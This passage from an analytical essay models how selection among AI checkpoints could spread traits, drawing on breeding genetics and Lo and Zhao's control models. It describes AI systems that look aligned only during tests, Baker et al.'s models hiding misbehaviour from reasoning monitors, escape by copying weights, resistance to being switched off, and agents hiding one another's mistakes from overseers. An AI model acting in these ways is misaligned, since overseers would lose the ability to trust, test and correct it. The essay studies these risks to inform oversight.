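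*S* comes in whatever units the trait has, such as litres of milk or points on a test, which makes it hard to compare selection on different traits. Walsh (2016) therefore recommends the selection intensity, *i*, which is *S* divided by the trait's standard deviation, σ. (The standard deviation measures how widely the candidates are spread around their average.) Putting *i*σ in place of *S* gives the form in Iowa State University's *Selection Response*:

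*R* = *i* × *h*² × σ

Suppose a developer has five candidate checkpoints, and that candidates of this kind average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 4. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will score about 74.7, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the average. With a heritability of 0.5, the next round of candidates will keep half of that advantage and average about 72.3.

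There are no agreed measurements of heritability for AI models, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a developer picks the best of five candidates in each of ten generations, and the trait is normally distributed with a heritability of 0.5 and a spread that never shrinks. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the trait's average rises by 10 × 1.16 × 0.5, or about 5.8 standard deviations. Only about one in 300 million of the original candidates would have scored as high as the average candidate does at the end. Ten generations are therefore enough to change a strictly selected trait greatly, and having had few generations doesn't mean that AI will evolve slowly in traits of this kind.

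The assumption that the spread never shrinks matters a lot. Holstein cattle produce new combinations of genes whenever two parents have a calf, but a developer that keeps one checkpoint depends on further training to make the next candidates differ. If the standard deviation falls by a fifth each generation, ten generations move the trait by only 2.6 of the original standard deviations, and no number of generations can move it more than 2.9. If the spread stays constant but heritability is 0.1, ten generations move it by 1.2.

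The response to selection grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. The best of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred lies 2.51 above it. A developer that makes a hundred candidates instead of five gets only about twice the response. Hendrycks cites a related result, Fisher's fundamental theorem, that populations adapt in proportion to their variation. This supports his view that having few different agents slows adaptation, but having five candidates instead of a hundred slows it only modestly.

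### Traits that come along with the chosen one

The same approach gives a prediction for hitchhiking traits. If breeders select trait X, the response of another trait Y in one generation is:

*CR* = *i* × *h*ₓ × *h*ᵧ × *r* × σᵧ

*CR* stands for correlated response. The term *i* is the intensity of selection on X, because nobody is selecting Y. The terms *h*ₓ and *h*ᵧ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σᵧ is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of X and Y vary together. For AI models, it would show whether checkpoints that pass on helpfulness also tend to pass on a habit of flattering the user.

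In the illustration above, X has a heritability of 0.5. If Y has the same heritability and a genetic correlation with X of 0.3, Y moves by 0.17 standard deviations per generation, or about 1.7 in ten generations, compared with 5.8 for X. Even this smaller shift can make a rare fault common. Suppose a model causes trouble only when Y is above a high threshold, and one candidate in a hundred starts out above it. After a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, about 28 in a hundred would be above it, although nobody chose models for Y.

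A developer that can measure Y can stop this by ranking candidates by X minus a penalty for Y, with the penalty set so that the average of Y does not change. If the two traits also have a correlation of 0.3 in ordinary test results, X still moves by about 5.5 standard deviations instead of 5.8, a loss of about 5 percent.

This calculation favours Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders can limit unwanted traits, but only for traits that the developer can measure well.

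### A small advantage with nobody choosing

Blind selection usually works with much smaller differences in copying. Suppose 1 percent of a large population of AI systems has a trait that leads to 5 percent more copies per generation, perhaps because it makes users slightly slower to switch an agent off. Suppose also that nobody picks systems for this trait and that every copy inherits it.

The easiest way to follow the trait is through its odds, meaning the number of systems that have it divided by the number that don't. A 5 percent advantage multiplies the odds by 1.05 every generation:

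odds after *t* generations = starting odds × 1.05ᵗ

The trait starts at odds of 1 to 99. Ten generations multiply those odds by 1.63, which brings the trait to about 1.6 percent of the population. It reaches half the population after about 94 generations and more than 99 percent after 200.

At OpenAI's recent pace of one leading model every two months, 200 generations would take more than thirty years, so a slight copying advantage among released models has almost no effect over any current planning period. This is the strongest argument for treating blind selection as negligible today, and it doesn't depend on developers being wise or competition being mild.

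How far a trait spreads depends on the size of its advantage and on what counts as a generation. A trait that doubles the number of copies would go from 1 percent to 91 percent of the population in ten generations. If agents copied themselves with small changes once a day, 200 generations would take less than seven months. Hendrycks is right that the number of generations matters more than the elapsed time, and at the pace he expects from AI-led development, an advantage of 5 percent would be decisive.

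Boudry's estimates of thousands of generations or millions of rounds are therefore too high if they refer to the spread of an existing trait. They may be closer to correct if they refer to building a complex drive from nothing, because that would take many separate improvements, and each would have to arise before it could spread.

### Chance when there are five lineages

The odds formula works for a population large enough that luck averages out. With five lineages, random drift can outweigh a small advantage.

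A simple model of this process has five frontier AI systems in each generation. Each new system descends from one of the previous five, picked at random. After enough generations, all five will descend from just one of the original systems. If no lineage has an advantage, each original system has a 20 percent chance of being that ancestor.

Now give one lineage a 5 percent advantage at every pick. The standard estimate of its chance of taking over, which population geneticists call the diffusion approximation, is:

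*u* = (1 − *e*^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))

Here *u* is the chance of taking over, *N* is the number of lineages, *s* is the advantage, *p* is the starting share, and *e* is about 2.718. With *N* = 5, *s* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.2, *u* is about 24 percent. The approximation is crude for so few lineages, but a version of the model that replaces one lineage at a time gives 22 percent, even closer to the 20 percent that luck alone would give. If twenty of a hundred lineages had the same advantage, *u* would be 86 percent.

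Having few lineages therefore weakens selection, as Hendrycks's test implies, but it doesn't keep the population stable. In the calculation with five places and no advantages, every frontier model descends from one original lineage after only about eight generations on average. By then, any oddity in that lineage could have spread to all of them. Real developers build mostly on their own earlier models, which slows the process a great deal. The calculation fits better when companies distil one another's products, or when a competitor replaces one that closes.

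Chance has the most influence inside a single company, because each choice leaves one winner. If one candidate in a hundred has a serious hidden flaw that does not affect its test scores, a given release has a 1 percent chance of having the flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that at least one release has it is about 10 percent over ten releases from one company, and about 40 percent over ten releases from each of five companies. Selection does not favour the flaw in this example, but if a company builds its next model from the flawed one's weights, the flaw may last for several generations.

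### How much information ten choices carry

The number of choices also limits how complicated a trait could become through choices alone. Information theory measures choices in bits, and one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of five candidates carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. Ten such choices carry at most 23.2 bits, because there are only 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different sequences of winners.

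That is about as much information as a seven-digit telephone number, far too little to specify a complex strategy, such as how to find a weakness in a company's servers, copy the weights and hide the evidence. Even if the developer chose among a thousand checkpoints each time, ten choices would provide only about 100 bits, while a model's weights consist of billions of numbers.

A few choices can still spread a complex trait that already exists. If one candidate in five is already disposed to mislead its testers, choosing that candidate once is enough to pass the disposition to the whole next generation. The limit supports Boudry's doubt that selection among releases could build a drive to dominate, but it is no grounds for reassurance about drives or skills that models already have for some other reason.

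The limit also applies only to choosing among candidates. Engineers who read a thousand pages of test results and then rewrite the training data put much more than 2.32 bits of information into the next model. They might remove a fault in one generation that choosing among candidates would take several to remove, though they might also introduce a new fault.

### Why training steps are not generations

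One objection is that models go through far more rounds of improvement than the release lists show. A long training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, each of which makes the model slightly better at its task. If each step counted as a generation, a variant with even a 5 percent advantage would have ample time to take over.

But training adjusts a single model, with no rivals to choose between. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. These calculations together make up the gradient, which determines how the program changes the weights:

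new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The limit on how much information choices can carry doesn't apply to gradient training, because the gradient gives a separate adjustment for every weight. Training can therefore build complicated skills that ten choices among five options could not specify.

Hendrycks might reply that evolution doesn't require reproduction. He relies on the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population, and says that it requires only a resemblance between one version and the next. The equation divides the change in the average of a trait into two parts:

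Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, so it measures the effect of selection. The other part is the average change between parent and offspring, Δ*z*, weighted by each parent's number of copies. For a single model in training, the covariance is zero because there is no other individual to leave more or fewer copies. All the change is in the second part, so by Hendrycks's formula ordinary training is not selection, however many steps it has.

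Some methods combine training with selection. A team may train several copies of a model side by side and occasionally overwrite the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each overwriting is a true generation of checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and the program makes the better ones more likely. This is less like selection than it seems, because the competing answers all come from one set of weights.

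Blind selection favours traits that lead to more copies, whereas training favours traits that improve the score. Training therefore favours a wish to go on existing only if it helps with the task, which it could in some cases. For example, if an agent earns points only while its program is running, training might strengthen a habit of keeping the program running, even without competition between models.

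The Price equation also accounts for the changes a developer makes by retraining its models between generations. The breeder's equation leaves these out because it assumes that offspring differ from their parents only through chance and imperfect inheritance. Retraining that lowers flattery by 0.17 standard deviations each generation would cancel the correlated response in the earlier illustration, while retraining that raises flattery would add to it. A single round of training could easily move the trait further than ten rounds of selection.

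Training and the choice of which candidate to release are most likely to favor the same traits when both use the same measure. Suppose a developer trains on ratings from users who enjoy compliments, one candidate in five turns out to be a flatterer, and flattery raises a candidate's rating by one standard deviation. If the developer releases the best-rated of five such candidates, it will release a flatterer about 41 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if it picked at random.

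## Mathematical models of human control over copying

Soon after Hendrycks published his argument in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him to turn it into a mathematical model. In a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a model, even though biology and economics have many suitable ones. He wanted any model to include two simple ideas. One is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and he doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant. The other is that people can offer AI systems something like an employment contract, which rewards good work, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

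*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes close to modelling the first idea. The November draft, by two finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends an older model of how shared risks shape inherited behaviour. Lo and Zhao disclose that language models helped with several derivations, but the results about control are short enough to check by hand.

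The individuals in their model are instances, and a generation is one cycle of training and deploying an AI model, which takes three months to a year. Each instance earns resources. It can spend them all on making more instances, which they call self-directed behaviour, or spend a fraction *c* on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour. These labels describe only what an instance does, whatever its goals.

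Cowen's first idea can be modelled as a reward for aligned instances. Suppose people give extra resources to an aligned instance with probability *s*, and mistakenly to a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If the reward equals a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, and an aligned instance gives up a fraction *c* to serve people, selection favours complete alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. If service uses 10 percent of output and the reward equals 20 percent, people need to be right at least 75 percent of the time. Cowen's optimism is therefore coherent, but it requires people to know which systems benefit them, which is harder than knowing which ones please them.

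### Four types under a penalty

Developers can also withhold copies, which Lo and Zhao represent with a replication penalty, π. An instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed leaves only a fraction 1 − π of the copies it otherwise would, so a penalty of 1 means deletion. Evaluators misjudge an instance with probability ε, whether or not it is self-directed.

The model has four heritable types. The self-directed type puts everything into its own copying. The compliant type provides the service, which reduces its copying by *c*. The display type is also self-directed, but gives up a fraction *d* of its copies to look aligned, and evaluators never catch it. The escape type gives up a fraction *x* of its copies to copy itself outside the channels that people control.

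A type's growth factor is the number of copies that one instance leaves in the next generation. In the table, *m* is the growth factor with no costs or penalties. The last three columns show the paper's example, where *m* is 1, the compliance cost is 0.10, the error rate is 0.10, the display cost is 0.15 and the escape cost is 0.20.

| Type | Growth factor | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
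| Self-directed | *m*[1 − (1 − ε)π] | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | *m*(1 − *d*) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | *m*(1 − *x*) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The type with the largest factor eventually takes over. This is the self-directed type under the lightest penalty, the compliant type under the middle one, and the display type under the harshest.

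Two comparisons give the exact limits. Compliance beats self-direction when

(1 − *c*)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives π(1 − 2ε + *c*ε) > *c*, so the penalty must satisfy

π > *c* / (1 − 2ε + *c*ε)

In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.81, or about 0.123. With a lighter penalty, the self-directed type loses less from the penalty than the compliant type loses from providing the service.

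Compliance beats display and escape when (1 − *c*)(1 − επ) is larger than both 1 − *d* and 1 − *x*. Only the cheaper of the two matters, and rearranging gives

π < (min(*d*, *x*) − *c*) / (ε(1 − *c*))

In the example this is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.556. Genuine compliance therefore wins only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556.

The upper limit exists because evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances. In the example, service reduces the compliant type's copies by 10 percent. Evaluators also misjudge one in ten compliant instances, so a penalty of 0.9 removes another 9 percent of the remaining copies on average. Display reduces copies by 15 percent however harsh the penalty is. Farmers who weed by eye have similarly produced weeds that resemble crops.

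False alarms would also raise the hidden selfish share in the earlier illustration with 1,000 checkpoints, where it stayed near 1 percent. If each test rejects a random tenth of the remaining harmless checkpoints, about 310 of the original 890 will survive ten rounds, along with all 10 hidden selfish ones, and the hidden share will rise to about 3 percent. Strict testing with frequent false alarms can therefore favour concealment, though slowly.

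The range of useful penalties depends heavily on the error rate. If the other numbers stay the same, there is no upper limit when the error rate is below about 5.6 percent, so even deleting every instance that looks self-directed would favour compliance. At an error rate of about 27 percent, the upper and lower limits meet and no penalty works.

No penalty works either if a system gives up less by looking aligned than by being aligned. The example's most doubtful assumption is that it gives up more. A system that recognises tests could behave well only during them, and because tests are a tiny part of a popular model's use, it might give up almost nothing by looking aligned.

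The escape type makes no difference in the example because display has a lower cost than escape. If perfect security made escape impossible, the upper limit would still be 0.556. Raising the cost of display above 0.19 would remove the limit if escape cost at least as much. Better custody of the weights therefore can't replace tests that are hard to fake, although custody lets developers impose a penalty.

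The paper's main evidence that penalties can produce display is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. They penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour but continued it. This happened through training, so it shows that display can arise but not that it spreads by being copied more than compliance.

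### What happens when control ends

If display has become common under control, ending the penalties will reveal self-directed behaviour that was already there. Lo and Zhao compare this to a treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. In their model, though, no instance changes its behaviour or intends to deceive anyone.

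Genuine compliance can disappear too, depending on what people do after a failure. Each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a flaw in shared weights, that hits every instance of a lineage at once. People then restore some of the instances. If they favour the ones that helped them, alignment works as insurance for the lineage, and selection can favour some of it even though it slows copying in normal times. Without other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

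*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

cut off at 0 and 1. Here *s* is the accuracy with which people restore aligned instances and not self-directed ones, and *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. With a shock in 2 percent of generations and a service that costs 10 percent, perfect accuracy and complete dependence on people sustain a share of 20 percent. That share falls to zero if accuracy drops to about 86 percent, or if the lineage's own ability reaches about a fifth of people's.

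If people restore instances without regard to behaviour, alignment has a cost, *c*, but no advantage. Each generation without a shock multiplies the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances by 1 − *c*. Lo and Zhao use a cost of 5 percent, rare shocks and 50 AI generations in one human generation of 25 to 30 years. The ratio then falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value. If the two types started out equally common, about 7 percent of instances would end up aligned and 93 percent self-directed.

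How quickly the aligned type declines depends on the number of AI generations. After ten generations, the factor is 0.60, and the aligned type makes up about 37 percent of the two types combined. After 120 generations, the paper's maximum for one human lifetime of reproduction, the factor is about 0.002.

The draft also simulates a gentler case, with a population of 101 types ranging from fully self-directed to fully aligned. The first 40 generations have a penalty of 0.3 and a reward for alignment. Both then end, but people continue to restore aligned instances more often than others. In the three cases simulated, selection eventually favours aligned shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but the average share over the first 50 generations is at least 0.87. The population typically takes 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come within 0.05 of its final share.

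The adjustment is much slower than the factor of 0.077 suggests, because people's preference for aligned instances offsets part of their disadvantage and because control has made the less aligned types rare. At two AI generations a year, it would take 300 to 1,100 years. If agents copied themselves with small changes once a day, it would take from less than two years to about six years. In either case, good behaviour soon after control ends would be poor evidence of how the population will eventually behave.

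Control can still have a lasting effect if it eliminates a type completely, whereas reducing self-directed types to 1 percent of the population only delays their return. Selection cannot bring back a missing type, so the population settles on the fastest-growing remaining type until training or copying errors produce a new one.

The calculations also assume that people stay able to evaluate systems and enforce penalties. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model a decline in this ability. Skills that don't depend on AI take effort to maintain and are useful only when AI systems fail, so fewer people keep them when failures are rare. In one example, control works only if 40 percent of people stay independent of AI. In the model, these skills spread through differences in human reproduction, which is far too slow to matter for the next few decades. But a company could lose the same ability in one budget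 round if it dismisses its testers after several years with few failures.

### Selection, learning and search

The long adjustment times come from a model in which types never learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares adaptation without learning to two faster kinds. In its model, each individual takes one of two actions, and the environment determines which action leads to copies. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its members take each action as often as that action succeeds, because a lineage that always takes the same action dies out the first time that action fails.

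The surroundings then change, and every mechanism starts from the same mixture of old and new behaviour.

- Under Darwinian adaptation, behaviour within a lineage is fixed. The population improves only as the better lineage grows.
- Lamarckian adaptation takes its name from the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Individuals learn, closing a fraction λ of the remaining gap each generation, and their descendants start from the improved behaviour.
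- Under agent-directed adaptation, an agent also makes several variants of its behaviour. An evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns in the same way.

Selection continues to operate in all three cases. In the paper's example, the success rate of one action rises from 40 to 60 percent, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation. In search, the agent makes one variant, which closes up to half of the gap. Removing 99 percent of the initial loss of growth takes about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 with both learning and search.

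Under selection alone, much of the delay occurs because the better lineage starts out rare. It has to multiply thousands of times before it affects the average, and if it is absent at the start, the population never adapts. With learning, the old lineage can improve, so adaptation doesn't depend on a rival replacing it.

The ranking requires learning to be fast enough. If Δ is the better lineage's initial advantage in growth per generation, measured in logarithms, Lamarckian adaptation has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian adaptation when

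λ > 1 − *e*^(−Δ)

In the example, the threshold is 0.078 and λ is 0.10, so the condition only just holds. When λ is 0.01, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, more than the Darwinian one. The paper proves the same ordering for average adaptation times only when the target is strict enough.

In this model, search always speeds up progress, but only because every variant moves in the direction the evaluator chose, whereas real changes to a program often make it worse. Adding variants also has diminishing returns. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but twenty reduce it only to about 3.7, because no single variant can close more than half of the gap.

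The agent is less independent than the name "agent-directed" suggests, because it chooses how many variants to make but an outside evaluator picks the best. A developer that makes the same number of candidates, keeps the best one and trains it further would get the same speed. Ordinary AI development therefore already resembles the faster mechanisms whenever successors inherit what earlier models learned, and estimates of the speed of blind selection are not an upper bound on how fast it can go.

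Speed helps only if the evaluator has the right target. When Lo and Zhao give it a wrong one, the measured loss shrinks exactly as fast as before, but the true loss settles above zero. Making more variants then gets the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner. If the evaluator in the example aims at 50 percent when the best value is 60, the agent's true loss never falls below about a quarter of its starting value.

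The population as a whole recovers in the model, because the lineage with the right behaviour keeps growing faster. But its advantage over the misdirected lineage is only about 2 percent per generation, so it would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. This recovery also requires that lineages grow according to their results in the world. If a developer instead copies whatever its evaluator prefers, growth depends on the mistaken score, and the better lineage may die out before it spreads.

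### Assumptions that fail for a few lineages

Both models assume a population so large that luck averages out, which is a poor description of five frontier lineages. In the example with a penalty of 0.3, the compliant type leaves 2.7 percent more copies than the display type. If one lineage in five is compliant and the others display, the earlier formula for drift gives the compliant one about a 22 percent chance of taking over, compared with 20 percent by luck alone. The upper limit on penalties therefore matters little in practice among so few lineages. A harsh penalty on openly self-directed systems would still matter, because at 0.9 they leave less than a quarter as many copies as compliant ones.

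The assumption that instances reproduce also fits AI development badly. In the model, an instance that earns more pays for more copies of itself, whereas developers actually allocate the hardware and choose which checkpoint to build on. Escape at a cost of 20 percent is equally unrealistic for an AI system whose weights stay in secure storage, because it cannot copy weights it cannot reach.

The assumption that types are fixed is a more serious simplification. Even when a successor starts from the old weights, developers retrain it, and they can turn a display type into a compliant one or the reverse. The control model includes neither training nor new variants. It also can't represent Cowen's contracts, because a type that can't change its behaviour can't respond to an incentive.

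The insurance argument also assumes that instances of one lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't. But instances that share weights may all act alike. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a related model of task performance and rules of conduct. In that model, if every copy puts the task first, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards good conduct. A lineage that always puts conduct first faces the same risk when the environment rewards task performance.

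In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours either complete alignment or none when all instances act together. With the earlier figures of 2 percent for shocks and 10 percent for the service, and with perfect accuracy, complete alignment survives only if a lineage's ability to restore itself stays below about 0.6 percent of people's. When instances were independent, the limit for having any alignment was about 20 percent.

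The model also leaves out competition between developers, which was central to Hendrycks's argument. It treats the people who impose penalties as a single body that loses nothing by imposing them, although Cowen had asked specifically for a model of choices in a decentralised process. The paper lists the role of organisations among its omissions.

Nobody has measured the costs either. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and test how much their results depend on the parameter values by drawing 400,000 random combinations. Selection favours enough alignment for the model's human population to survive in 2.4 percent of combinations with their starting ranges, and in 99.7 percent with more frequent shocks, more accurate restoration, lower alignment costs and a lower requirement. Neither figure is a real-world probability.

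The cost of compliance is probably the most useful of these numbers to measure, because developers could estimate it from sales and test results. If customers value compliant systems enough to cancel the cost, *c* is zero. In the example of the four types, a penalty of any size then favours genuine compliance over the other three.

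## Records of animal and plant breeding

Breeders have measured several quantities that Lo and Zhao had to assume in their models, such as how strictly people choose and how fast a population responds. They have also recorded, sometimes decades late, the other changes that came with the traits they chose.

### Tame foxes in Siberia

The best-known experiment began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev tested whether breeding silver foxes for tameness alone would produce the other features of domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*).

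An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Staff then sorted the foxes into classes. Those in the lowest fled or bit, those in the middle put up with petting, and those in the top wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands.

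In the years before Trut wrote, the team typically bred no more than 4 or 5 percent of male foxes and about 20 percent of females. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any tameness would come from breeding. Elite pups made up 18 percent of the total by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

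This is good evidence that people can change a social disposition by controlling who reproduces, which Boudry and Friederich meant their example of dogs to show. The foxes' physiology changed as well as their behavior. After 12 generations, their resting level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, was little more than half that of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 it had halved again. A fox that had only learned to hide its fear would presumably still have had high levels of these hormones. Developers who want to know whether they have bred a compliant model or one that only acts compliant need a similar measurement of the model's internals.

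But the foxes changed much more slowly than the breeder's equation predicts. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes react defensively to an experimenter. Breeding from the tamest 4.5 percent of males and 20 percent of females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.75, so the expected response is 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread, and foxes above a fixed level of tameness count as elite, then the rise in the elite share from 18 percent to about 75 percent corresponds to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations. The equation predicts that shift in about three generations, but it took 20 to 25.

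The gap has several possible causes. The percentages of animals bred describe recent years, and selection may have been looser before. The team also avoided inbreeding by crossing its foxes with animals from commercial farms, which would have brought back genes for less tame behavior. Once a third of the pups are in the top class, that class no longer helps a breeder choose among them. Developers have the same problem when most of their candidates score near the maximum on a test. Whatever the causes, the earlier illustration is best read as a high estimate of how far a trait can move (5.8 standard deviations after ten rounds of picking the best of five checkpoints).

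### Spots, floppy ears and the founders' history

Belyaev reasoned that the genes that influence behaviour also regulate hormones, which influence how an embryo develops, so selecting for tameness should change the body as well. Trut reports that white patches began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations, then floppy ears and curled tails, and, after 15 to 20 generations, shorter legs and tails. Many biologists took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of features that appears whenever people breed animals for tameness. Such a syndrome would be a striking precedent for AI, because it would mean that selecting for one behaviour reliably brings unrelated traits with it.

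Lord, Larson and colleagues disputed this reading in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton started a fox farm in 1887. Farmers there bred for unusual coats, and by the 1920s their foxes were friendly enough for Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, to pose with one in his arms. Frank supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Researchers had tested the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, and all 24 had Canadian ancestry.

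Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for saying that a trait came with tameness. The trait must appear or become more common when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in selected than in unselected animals, and tamer animals within the selected population must be more likely to have it. They compiled the following frequencies.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Present earlier in Canada? |
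|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears that stay floppy past three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears, which feature in nearly every popular account, are rare in both groups, at nearly the same rate. White patches and curled tails differ much more between the groups. But Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have these traits, and without such data nobody can say whether the traits are tied to tameness. Both populations descend from few animals, so even large differences could be due to genetic drift. The researchers judging a fox's behaviour could also see its coat, and may have favoured spotted animals without noticing.

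Some of this criticism applies to the retellings more than to the experiment. Trut had written in 1999 that the founders came from fur farms and were tamer than wild foxes, and that most of the new physical traits were rare. She also rejected inbreeding as an explanation, partly because some of the traits come from dominant genes, which could not have stayed hidden in the founders. That argument does not rule out drift, because chance can make a dominant gene common as easily as a recessive one.

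Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but found the three conditions too restrictive, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. The anthropologist Melinda Zeder also objected, in *Straw Foxes* (2020). Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that the shared features are doubtful, because researchers often compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. One study compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which later turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic horses. Lord and colleagues accept only tameness as common to all domestic animals, and they say this is because people define domestication partly by tameness.

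The critics have the stronger argument about the foxes. White patches may well have spread with tameness, but the correlated-response formula requires a genetic correlation between the two, and no one has reported one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that traits breeders didn't select for appear together in a predictable set. It is much stronger evidence about tameness itself.

The founders' history also affects how to interpret the experiment's speed. Friendly foxes already existed, so Belyaev's team was making an existing disposition more common, not creating one. When his institute tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity at all. Lord and colleagues mention a study in which breeders who started with nervous dogs got a change in three generations. This fits the earlier point about checkpoints, that a few choices can spread a disposition some candidates already have.

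### Hens chosen by the cage

The fox breeders judged each animal by how it treated people, but egg production also depends on how hens treat one another. Hens kept in groups peck and sometimes eat their cage mates, and according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop tend to be the most aggressive. A farmer who breeds from the best layers can therefore end up with fewer eggs.

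Geneticists describe this by splitting a hen's inherited influence in two. Her direct effect is what her genes do to her own performance. Her associative effect, in the terms of *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, is what they do to the performance of each animal around her. In a cage of *n* hens, her total contribution is

*T* = *D* + (*n* − 1)*A*

where *D* is the direct effect and *A* is the effect on each cage mate. Take a hen in a cage of nine who lays 20 more eggs a year than average, but whose pecking costs each of the other eight 5 eggs. Her total contribution is 20 − 8 × 5, or −20. A breeder who ranks hens by their own eggs will choose her, and a breeder who ranks cages by their total will probably reject her whole cage.

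*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how the geneticist William Muir bred hens in the 1990s. He housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, and kept or rejected each family as a unit based on the group's survival and the number of eggs it laid. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone and had no cage mates to attack them. The effect on egg output must have been large too, because more hens survived to lay.

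Such a steep fall in four generations is impressive, particularly because ordinary breeding has made little progress on this trait. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* reports heritabilities for mortality of only 3.2 to 9.9 percent and notes that the usual methods ignore a hen's effect on her group. However, Muir's control hens lived alone, so comparing them with the selected line does not rule out an improvement in conditions in the shared cages over the same years.

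An experiment with Japanese quail offers a better comparison because the breeders ran two lines side by side. They limited both lines' access to food and selected for heavier birds at six weeks, using direct effects alone in one line and total contribution in the other. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports the results after 23 rounds of selection over six generations. The birds chosen for total contribution gained 0.52 grams per hatch, with a standard error of 0.25. The birds chosen for direct effects gained nothing, and their deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch, with a standard error of 0.15. Both effects are only about twice their standard errors, so their sizes are uncertain, but the direction agrees with Muir's result. Selection for a bird's own growth seems to have produced birds that did better at their neighbours' expense, so the gains and losses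 cancelled out.

The lesson for AI developers is that scoring individual agents or the whole group determines whether they get quarrelsome or cooperative agents, even if they intend neither. Suppose a company runs nine agents on one software project and builds its next model from whichever agent completed the most tasks. An agent can raise its count by taking the easy tasks or by overwriting the others' work. If the company scores the finished project instead, those habits count against the candidate.

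AI models are unusually well suited to group selection. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which it works best: small groups, close relatives within each group, little movement between groups, and no survivors from groups that fail. Biologists think these conditions are rare in nature. A developer can meet all of them by testing each candidate model in a team of its own identical instances and deleting the candidates whose teams do badly.

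Muir's hens also show that the resulting good behaviour may be narrow. His method favoured hens that spared their cagemates, but it did not select for gentleness towards any others. Agents chosen for their team's joint output might likewise cooperate well with one another and hide one another's mistakes from the person who checks the work. A developer who wants agents to be honest with their overseer would have to include the overseer's results in the score.

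### A lethal gene in a champion bull

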